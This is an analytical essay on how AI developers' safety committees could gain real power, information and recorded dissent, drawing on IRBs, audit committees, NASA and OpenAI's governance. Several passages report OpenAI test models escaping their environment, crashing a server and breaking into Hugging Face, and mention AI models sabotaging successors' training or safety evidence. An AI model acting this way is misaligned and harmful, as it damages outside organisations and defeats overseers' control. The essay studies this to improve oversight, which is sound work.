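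Real votes are also correlated. Members read the same report, hear the same briefing and may have trained in the same laboratories, so a misleading test result will probably mislead all of them. If all five always vote alike, the committee stops 70% of unsafe releases and blocks 10% of safe ones under every rule in the table, and four of its members add nothing. If they vote alike half the time and independently the other half, a majority with no tied members stops 77% of unsafe releases, compared with 84% when votes are always independent, and a single-member veto stops 85%, compared with 99.8%. To get the benefit of five votes, a developer would need members who have no ties and who draw on different evidence.

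### A launch before the review

A review body's veto has no effect if the company deploys the model before the body has reviewed it. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major models before deployment. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing with users in India before the board had approved it.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the episode in *Musk v. Altman*. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. Her remark about the model's risk did not help their case, which makes it more believable.

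Microsoft had the model and the users, so it could begin the test without the Deployment Safety Board's approval even if no board member was biased or timid. A rule that requires approval needs something to stop staff from going ahead without it, such as a technical lock that keeps a model off the company's servers until the committee has signed off. In hospitals, a pharmacy can do this by refusing to hand out an experimental drug without proof of the IRB's approval.

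### Advice that a company can ignore

Axon asked its ethics board about a trial of Taser-equipped drones with the police, and a majority of members advised against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced a much larger plan for drones in schools. Most of the board resigned over that plan, and Axon paused the project after the resignations.

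Axon broke no rule by not asking the board about the larger plan, because the board could only advise. The members eventually had some influence by resigning, but they could do that only once. Their advice against the trial had also given Axon a reason not to ask, since it could expect them to oppose the larger plan too. Executives who only have to listen to a committee lose little by skipping it when they already know what it will say.

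OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group too can only advise. It may still have a lot of influence when it and the chief executive agree about most risks. One advantage of an advisory body over a binding one is that its members may feel freer to criticise a launch because they know they can't stop it.

### Models in use inside the company

A committee that votes only on public release may act too late. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and a vote on release could not have prevented this. Developers' own staff also use new models for programming and research, often with wide access to company systems, weeks or months before the public can use them.

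Anthropic expects the near-term risk of AI sabotage to be greatest with models that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A review body that never sees internal deployments would therefore miss much of the danger.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers internal use of models, but mostly after that use has begun. A Risk Report must include an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. Such models include any that the company uses for large-scale research without human direction. If staff start using such a model between reports, the next report must explain how they decided to and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic also has up to 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding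 that an internal model poses these greater risks. The company does have a review process before internal deployment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a section to it. But under the policy, the board and the trust generally learn of approvals after the executives have given them.

For OpenAI's SSC, the scope of the power is less clear. Paragraph 9 of the memorandum refers to "model development and deployment", which seems to cover training and internal use, but paragraph 11 mentions only halting a release. If the contract follows paragraph 9, the committee could stop a training run, but under the narrower wording it may have to wait until OpenAI wants to release the model.

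Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to models in internal use, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* largely covers models that the company deploys externally. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Stopping an internal model therefore seems to depend more on the company's voluntary rules than stopping a public one does.

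A part-time committee could not vote on every experimental version of a model, but it could set conditions for internal use in advance, such as no internet access until certain tests are complete. It could then suspend the work if staff broke those conditions. Institutional review boards (IRBs) supervise long studies in a similar way.

### If the review isn't finished

A developer also has to decide whether a release can go ahead on its planned date or must wait if the committee hasn't finished its review. American drug trials are subject to both kinds of rule. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the FDA and may generally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. But the company also needs an IRB's approval, and the trial can't start until the IRB gives it, however long that takes.

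The two phrases in OpenAI's memorandum differ on whether a model can be released before the SSC approves it. If the committee has a right of approval, the model should wait, but if the committee only has authority to halt a release, the model goes out unless the members act in time. Kolter has said that questions before the "final review" delayed models, which suggests that OpenAI has been waiting for approval in practice.

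This difference can also decide a close vote. From late 2024 until September 2026, the SSC apparently had four members, so it could split two against two. In the earlier example, where each member votes to stop an unsafe release with probability 0.7, a four-member committee stops 65% of unsafe releases if it needs three votes to stop one. If it needs three votes to approve a release, a tie blocks it, and the committee stops 92% of unsafe releases but also blocks about 5% of safe ones, up from under 1%. When five members all vote yes or no, requiring a majority to stop a release gives the same result as requiring a majority to approve it.

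Anthropic's policy lets it release a model before outside reviewers have finished. When a Risk Report goes to outside review, the reviewers receive it within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. Until then, directors can vote on a report without the reviewers' opinion, even when their vote is required.

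OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, at least at first, and treated uncertainty about the model's capabilities as a reason to slow down. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this only the night before and had not finished testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

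But for a model that has definitely reached the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to stop development, not just slow it, until suitable safeguards exist. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered a pause that the company disclosed on August 18. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, before it had updated the framework to specify which safeguards a Critical model needs. A requirement to wait for safeguards is hard to apply if nobody has specified which ones are needed.

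Making every release wait for approval has drawbacks too. A committee could block a product by never putting it on the agenda, and no member would have to defend the decision. Executives would also complain, with some justification, about part-time directors who take a month to read a report while a competitor launches. A deadline would address that complaint, but if the model is released automatically when the deadline passes, staff can leave the committee too little time for review by sending it 400 pages the day before.

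A better rule would start the review period only when the committee's members agree that they have the material they need. If they then miss the deadline, they could extend it once by a recorded vote, giving their reasons, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime. The committee would have to decide eventually, and executives would gain nothing by sending the evidence late.

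## What the committee is told, and by whom

A committee can halt a release over a danger only if it knows about the danger, and the staff who train and test a new model know the most about it. They work for executives who want to release the model and who decide their pay and whether they keep their jobs. Few employees would falsify a test result, but all of them have to decide which results go on the first page of a report and whether to mention an odd event. These decisions affect the first term in the three-step test, the probability that the committee is told.

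### From the evaluator to the committee

Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI finds that a model behaves dangerously in one test run out of fifty. The finding could get lost at several points as it passes through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the company's leadership to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

| Who has the finding | What could happen to it |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Takes it for a fault in the test and doesn't record it |
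| Evaluator's manager | Asks for more runs, which finish after the launch |
| Authors of the Capabilities Report | Give an average that hides the worst runs |
| SAG | Decides that existing safeguards cover it |
| Chief executive or delegate | Accepts the risk and passes on only the conclusion |
| Staff who brief the SSC | Leave it out of the summary |

People can do all of this in good faith, because a rare result often does come from a fault in the test, and nobody could read a report that included every anomaly.

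Small losses add up, however. If each of the six passes on 90% of serious findings, the committee hears of 0.9⁶ = 53% of them. Making any one of the six perfect would raise that to 59%. If evaluators could also write to the committee directly, and did so for only 30% of serious findings regardless of what happened on the usual route, the committee would miss a finding only when both routes failed. It would hear of 1 − 0.47 × 0.7 = 67%. These numbers are hypothetical, and in practice the two routes would often fail together, because an evaluator who mistakes a danger for a fault won't report it to anyone.

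The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how a warning can fail to reach decision-makers even when everyone involved is honest. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in temperatures below 53°F (12°C). Their managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion, and NASA's middle managers considered the matter settled. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice.

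### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committees

In 2002, internal auditors at the telephone company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, began to find false entries in the accounts. The finance director, Scott Sullivan, who was behind the fraud and supervised Cooper day to day, asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper went to the chair of the audit committee instead. Within weeks WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting, and the following month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

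Section 301 of the Act gives the audit committee the power to hire and pay the outside auditor and to settle the auditor's disputes with management. It also requires the auditor to report directly to the committee. Under section 204, the auditor must tell the committee if it has discussed alternative ways of accounting for an item with managers, what they were, and which one it prefers. Managers therefore can't easily present their own figure as the only reasonable one.

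The committee must also set up a procedure for complaints about the accounts that lets employees raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay for them and for the auditor, and the committee decides how much, so a finance director can't end an investigation by refusing to fund it.

Some evidence suggests that complaint channels are useful. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports that employees made through their companies' internal systems. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This may be because employees report more at well-run companies, but the result still suggests that many complaints aren't a bad sign. If an AI developer's committee receives none, it has reason to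 ask whether staff know about the channel or trust it.

The Act covers internal auditors, the closest equivalent to a developer's evaluation staff, in much less detail. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and their audit committees to meet with it separately from management. The company largely decides who sets the internal auditors' pay.

### Who internal auditors report to

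The obvious remedy is to have internal auditors report to the audit committee instead of to management. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested this in *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, using two experiments in which a total of 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical case. The researchers varied how high the risk was and whether the assessment would go to the audit committee or to management.

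Auditors who reported to the committee gave *lower* assessments of the risk. They also saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, and Norman and colleagues concluded that these perceived threats led them to lower their assessments.

The auditors' worry is understandable. A manager who hears about a problem privately can fix it without embarrassment. If the committee hears first, the manager has to explain the problem to directors, and may retaliate against an auditor who still depends on managers for cooperation and perhaps for the next job. The committee might also overreact to a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

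Because the experimenters decided who reported to whom, differences between companies can't explain the result. But a hypothetical case doesn't threaten anyone's career, and the experiment can't show which group judged the risk correctly, since auditors who reported to management may have exaggerated it.

Studies of real companies mostly favour involving the committee. *Serving Two Masters* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2010) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 134 large American companies. Internal auditors spent more of their budget on checking the company's controls where the audit committee had more control over internal audit relative to management. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 189 heads of internal audit and compared their answers with the companies' abnormal accruals. Internal audit was associated with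 more reliable accounts only where it was both competent and independent of management.

Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, combined several features of internal audit, including its reporting line, into one measure of quality. In 528 annual observations of 218 companies, higher quality was associated with less evidence of earnings manipulation. The combined measure can't show how much the reporting line contributed. All three studies are also limited because companies choose their own arrangements.

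The experiment and the surveys may not conflict. The experiment changed who received the assessment. *Serving Two Masters* also looked at who controlled the internal auditors' budget and who could dismiss their head. Auditors may well soften bad news for a committee that only receives their reports while managers control their careers, and speak more freely to a committee that can protect them. No study has tested that explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

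Inviting evaluators to brief an AI developer's committee may therefore not be enough. If the head of research still decides their pay and promotion, they will brief it from roughly the same position that made Norman's auditors cautious. The committee would also need to approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of whoever leads the evaluations.

Career hopes, like threats, can affect what evaluators tell the committee. Some companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found that these companies' accounts were less reliable, in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*. An evaluator who hopes to join the team that builds the next model is in a similar position to those auditors.

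### Ethics boards with too much to read

A committee can also receive more information than it can use. In June 1998 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported, in *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform*, that the boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". The number of initial reviews had grown by an average of 42% in five years at the boards the inspectors examined. Two years earlier, the General Accounting Office had found that some boards with heavy workloads spent only one or two minutes on a study.

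Once a study had begun, boards learned little about it unless the investigators told them. The boards received many reports of patients who had fallen ill in trials at other hospitals, but often without the context needed to interpret them. Ten heart attacks could mean a drug is dangerous if 100 people took it, but could mean very little if 10,000 elderly people did.

In 2000 the Inspector General found that the government had carried out few of the recommended reforms, but regulators had become stricter. In May 1999 they suspended federally supported research on human subjects at Duke University's medical centre for several days, and many universities then hired more staff for their boards.

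It is hard to say how much this helped. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) examined 43 studies and found that boards differed widely in how they applied the rules and how long they took, but it found little evidence on whether their work protected subjects. *How Closely Do Institutional Review Boards Follow the Common Rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) drew on recordings of board meetings at ten leading medical centres. The boards often reached a decision without discussing every criterion in the federal regulations, although members may have considered some of them before the meeting. Federal rules that took effect in 2019 reduced the workload by ending the yearly renewal of many low-risk studies.

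An AI developer's committee has far fewer cases than a hospital board, so it shouldn't have to decide any of them in two minutes. But each case is much larger, and the evidence changes while members are reading it because engineers keep training the model. Hospital boards at least have permanent offices that check whether an application is complete and chase investigators for missing documents.

### What OpenAI's committee can ask for

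According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the SSC reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released in 2024, and would continue to get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on the monitoring of models after release. These reports cover the planned parts of a model's life reasonably well, but a strange event during the testing of an experimental model doesn't clearly belong in either kind.

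Paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's memorandum also lets the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, observe meetings of OpenAI Group's board and attend those of its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, and anything else it shares with the board about safety and security. Delaware News (2025) lists the same rights in Delaware's agreement with OpenAI.

Kolter's right to information depends on what managers send to OpenAI Group's board. If managers don't tell the board about an incident, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle him to hear about it. An audit committee is better placed because its outside auditor must by law tell it certain things, whether or not managers want it to.

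Paragraph 13 goes further, requiring OpenAI Group to give the OpenAI Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This resembles an audit committee's power to set its own budget, but the power belongs to the Foundation's whole board, which largely overlaps with OpenAI Group's. Any employees the Foundation borrows would also still have their careers at the company.

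The memorandum doesn't mention a confidential channel from employees to the SSC or a right for the SSC to hire its own experts. Paragraph 20 does let the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain transactions. The memorandum doesn't prevent the Foundation from hiring experts for the SSC too, and the Foundation could easily afford to.

The committee does not seem to have used these rights to build a staff. Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that leaving the work to volunteer directors alone would be "a big failure mode". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which he co-wrote, also argued that the SSC would need to be well resourced to be effective. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain still found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people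 for grantmaking and general operations, the first full-time ones in March, but had no chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his answer doesn't settle whether anyone helps the SSC. But it suggests he sees safety mainly as the company's job.

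Not For Private Gain opposes OpenAI. Three of the five people who signed its September report work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on September 29, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI may also have lent staff to the committee without announcing it. The company could answer the criticism by saying how many people work for the SSC and who employs them.

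The committee is limited by its directors' time. It would probably have five members, and if each gave one day a week, which is a lot for a volunteer, together they would do the work of one full-time employee.

Since the September report, Paul Christiano has joined the committee, and he can judge technical evidence that most directors can't. The outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November could become a second source of information for the committee, but neither change gives it a staff of its own.

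OpenAI's first annual report on its mission would be a natural place to describe the committee's resources. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires public reports at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain expected the first soon after late October 2026, the anniversary of the restructuring. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The report only has to cover progress towards the mission, so it might include little about the SSC.

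### Safety staff under a research executive

OpenAI changed its evaluators' reporting line in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work had included testing for dangerous abilities, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

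The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI also divided the preparedness team's work among existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and told Constantin that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the team ended just before the Hugging Face incident, but the date the Financial Times gave is after it.

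Both accounts put senior staff in charge of separate areas of risk, so they differ less than they seem to. The main question for the SSC is whether anyone below Jain still considers those areas together. If a model had moderate biological knowledge and a moderate ability to deceive its testers, someone who saw both results might be worried, while two specialists who each saw only one might not be.

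Merging safety with research puts safety staff alongside the researchers, so they learn about a new training method earlier and can influence it. But an executive responsible for research progress now stands between the evaluators and the top of the company. Companies accept a similar arrangement when internal auditors report to the finance director, and Cooper's experience at WorldCom shows the risk. If Jain could report directly to the SSC, and the committee had a say over her pay and dismissal, the company would keep most of the advantage of the merger.

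### What OpenAI's earlier directors heard

Former OpenAI directors say the board had trouble getting information well before the SSC existed. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes were working.

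*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that Altman told the board that the joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. According to Hagey, the directors learned about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India from an employee rather than from Altman. The employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting.

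These accounts come largely from one side of a bitter dispute. OpenAI considered ChatGPT a modest research preview when it launched, and many companies wouldn't consult their directors about one. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's next board, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concerns about product safety. That conclusion is about why the directors acted, not whether Altman's statements to them were accurate. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

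The three additions are the most useful example for a review body because Toner discovered the problem by asking for a document. A director with the right to see original records and the time to read them doesn't have to decide whether to trust the chief executive.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of what information reaches the company's leadership. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, staff saw models escaping their test environment in late May, about two months before the attack, and let the evaluation run. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

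Not For Private Gain gives the later dates, mostly from OpenAI's accounts. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the models crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

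Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The June 27 decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, since people who test hacking abilities expect models to do alarming things. But the responders were deciding whether to keep accepting a risk to other organisations, and review bodies exist to examine that kind of decision.

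OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* offers a possible reason why the warnings weren't escalated further. The company writes that it "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue" and only later saw it as a case of models pursuing tasks in ways nobody wanted. Security engineers normally respond to a breach by closing the hole and restoring the service, as they did in July. If staff had classified the earlier events as evidence about the model's behaviour, the events would have been more likely to reach the SAG, and from there perhaps the SSC.

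Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives a more general warning that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the employees' messages, but it relied on the anonymous workers for the claim that the company added no security measures afterwards. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

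The emails show that leadership knew of the concern about monitoring before the attack. They don't show when Altman or other executives learned that models had escaped.

There is also no public evidence that the SSC knew about the earlier escapes. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about them or whether it had any part in the decisions to continue testing. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of two problems OpenAI has. If nobody told the committee, its power to halt OpenAI's work made no difference, and it needs better information. If it knew and let the tests continue, it needs different members or more time.

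OpenAI has said that the SSC oversees the investigation of the incident, so the committee knows about it now, but it still depends on the company's employees for the facts. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been involved in the investigation, and that they and the company dispute the circumstances. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who work on the next investigation will remember that the company, and apparently not the committee, decides whether they keep their jobs.

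OpenAI could rely less on its staff's judgement by listing events that employees must report to the SSC's chair within a day, whatever they think the cause is. The list could include any escape from a test environment and any decision to continue a test after one. Under this rule, the committee should have heard in late May, and the responders' advice on June 27 would have gone to someone outside the team running the tests. The list would have to be short, because hospital boards received more reports of harm than they could interpret, and five part-time directors without a staff would have the same trouble much sooner.

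## Recorded votes and protected dissent

A dissent record is a written account, made at the time, of how each member voted, what members disputed and why. Outsiders don't know whether anyone at OpenAI argued on June 27 for stopping the evaluation whose models later attacked Hugging Face. If someone did and nobody wrote it down, investigators have to rely on what people remember after the attack, when everyone has a reason to remember having doubts.

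A record of votes and dissents lets an outsider check later whether someone gave a warning. It also makes overruling a member riskier for an executive, because the objection will be on file if something goes wrong. The dissenter gets some protection too. Under Delaware company law, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic, directors who approve an unlawful dividend are personally liable for it, but a director who voted against it can escape liability by having the dissent entered in the company's books.

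A committee can also use the record to check how well its members' objections predict serious incidents. Suppose it approves 40 models, ten of them against at least one member's objection. Three of those ten cause a serious incident, compared with one of the other 30. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, so the committee would have some reason to order extra tests after every split vote.

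### What ethics boards must write down

Federal regulations require the minutes of an institutional review board (IRB) to show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for, voted against and abstained. The minutes must also give the board's reasons for requiring changes or refusing a study, and summarise any "controverted issues" and how members resolved them. Controverted issues are those that cause "controversy and dispute" among members at a meeting, according to *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), guidance from FDA and the office that oversees federally funded research.

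The minutes don't have to record how each member voted. An acceptable entry might show 12 votes for, one against and one abstention, with a note that a fifteenth member was recused. The minutes should identify the recused member and give the reason, and the board may not record a recusal as an abstention. A recused member no longer counts towards the quorum, while an abstaining member does. Since a study needs the approval of a majority of the members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If seven of the 15 members present vote for a study, two vote against and six abstain, the study fails.

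Institutional review boards must keep the minutes of their meetings for at least three years after the research ends and let federal inspectors read and copy them. The same rule, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *IRB Records*, requires boards to keep the proposals they reviewed, any scientific evaluations, progress reports and reports of injuries to subjects. Inspectors can therefore compare a board's decisions with the information it had.

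Regulators have cited boards for minutes that were missing, gave the wrong attendance or described votes only as "passed unanimously". Few studies examine how well minutes meet the rule. *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* surveyed 26 boards, relying on their own descriptions of their minutes, and 19 (73%) reported that the minutes named members who abstained and gave the reason.

Minutes can satisfy the rule and still be of little use. *Managing What You Can’t Measure*, an article about software for these boards, says minutes are typically uninformative to members who return to a study later. They often contain only the minimum that the regulations require, presumably because boards worry about liability. A vote count alone also doesn't show whether every member spoke. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that a few people often dominate the discussion, and suggests reading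 minutes or recordings to find out whether some members' views are systematically absent.

### Directors who vote no in China

Since late 2004, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the name and reasons of any independent director who objects to a board proposal. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) uses these disclosures from 2004 to 2012 to compare directors who objected with colleagues who approved the same proposal at the same meeting. Differences between companies therefore can't explain who objected.

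Directors rarely objected. Those with careers still to protect, meaning younger directors and those whose reputation mattered more to them, did so more often. Dissenters later gained more directorships at other companies and were less likely to be penalized by regulators. The companies' governance also improved, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to the published objections. Much of that benefit would presumably have been lost if the companies had kept the objections private.

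*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2016) found that Chinese directors tended to dissent near the end of a relationship, in the 60 days before they or the board's chair left. Dissent was also associated with the departure of the chair who had appointed the director. This fits the American studies of co-opted directors, which found that directors monitor less well when they owe their seats to the current chief executive. A rule that makes companies record dissent doesn't help much if members wait until they are leaving to express it.

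### American directors who resign

American companies don't publish directors' individual votes, so outsiders usually learn of a serious disagreement only when someone leaves. A rule in force since 2004 requires a listed company to report within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. The company must describe the circumstances, file any letter the director wrote about them, and let the director respond publicly to its account.

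In 2006 the venture capitalist Tom Perkins quit the board of Hewlett-Packard in protest at how its chair had investigated boardroom leaks. The company reported his resignation without giving a reason, reasoning that his quarrel was with the chair, not the company. Perkins objected, and it came out that investigators had obtained the phone records of directors and journalists under false pretences. In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Hewlett-Packard should have disclosed the disagreement. Perkins was rich and stubborn, and a director who wanted to be invited onto other boards might not have objected.

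Many directors apparently do leave quietly. Dewally and Peck's *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010) found that about half of the outside directors who publicly announced their resignations criticised the company, while the other half said they were too busy. *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth When They Resign?*, by Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, reports that companies tended to do poorly after directors gave vague reasons like this for leaving. Some of those directors had probably seen trouble coming and chosen not to mention it.

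They may have been prudent, since Marshall (2010), in *Are Dissenting Directors Rewarded?*, found that American directors who resigned in protest ended up with fewer board seats elsewhere, the opposite of the Chinese result. The two countries differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that a Chinese director can object and stay, whereas these Americans had publicly broken with their companies. A member who records a dissenting vote gives up less than one who resigns and, unlike those who quit Axon's ethics board, is still there for the next decision.

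If OpenAI Group lists its shares, the resignation rule will cover only the company's own directors. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the company's, so both could leave the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) over an unsafe release without triggering a filing. The Foundation could close this gap by promising to report such resignations on the same terms.

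### NASA's formal dissent

Engineering organisations have tried to make disagreement a normal step in a decision, so that nobody has to resign over it. NASA did this after losing a second space shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and all seven astronauts died when the damaged wing failed on the way back. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had asked for images of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads.

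Under NASA's current rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it anyway, or make a formal dissent. A formal dissent goes through these steps:

1. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and each side's recommendation.
2. They present it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
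3. The manager decides, and the decision and its reasons go on record.
4. The dissenter can appeal to the next level, and ultimately to NASA's head, the Administrator.

The joint document keeps managers from hearing about a dispute only from the side that won it, which is a common failure. NASA also gave its engineering and safety staff a line of authority separate from project managers, so a dissenter's boss is less likely to be responsible for meeting a launch date.

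The best-known test came in June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, partly because they agreed the crew could shelter there. The shuttle Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

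The landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even a one-in-twenty risk usually turns out well. But everyone knew who had accepted the risk and on what grounds, which would have been harder to establish for Columbia. In early 2009, NASA did delay a later launch of Discovery by about a month, after engineers said in long reviews that they couldn't yet rule out the failure of a fuel system valve.

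Both cases involved a single vehicle under intense public attention, and the dissenters in 2006 were among the most senior people in the agency. There doesn't seem to be public data on how often junior staff use the process or what happens to them afterwards. An engineer in Rocha's position would still have to sign a document that his manager's manager would read.

OpenAI could adopt most of this without changing who decides. If a member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or an evaluator objected to a release, the two sides would write a joint page, which would go to the chief executive and the SSC at the same time. In the three-step test, this would mainly raise the probability that the committee hears of a danger, because staff who summarise the group's recommendation couldn't leave out the objection.

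### Objections to recorded votes

Members who know that others will read their words may choose them more carefully and argue less. The US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee is an unusually good test of this because, until October 1993, most of its members believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. They then learned that verbatim transcripts went back many years, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

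Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members voiced disagreement less often in meetings after the change. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members said and found that less experienced members seemed better prepared afterwards but also conformed more. The researchers concluded that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity, based on how much members influenced one another's later remarks.

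The Federal Reserve published votes by name both before and after 1993, so these studies measure the effect of releasing transcripts, not votes. They suggest that a safety committee should record votes and short written reasons but let members think aloud without being recorded. Under federal guidance for IRBs, minutes similarly don't need to include everything members said.

Legal exposure is a more serious problem for the company. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect a Delaware company's minutes, and a written warning would be valuable evidence against executives who ignored it. Lawyers therefore often prefer short minutes, but those carry their own legal risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, to sue its directors, partly because the minutes showed no regular discussion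 of food safety. Fear of a lawsuit is also one reason a record makes executives hesitate to overrule someone, so a developer can't remove all the legal risk without losing some of the record's benefit.

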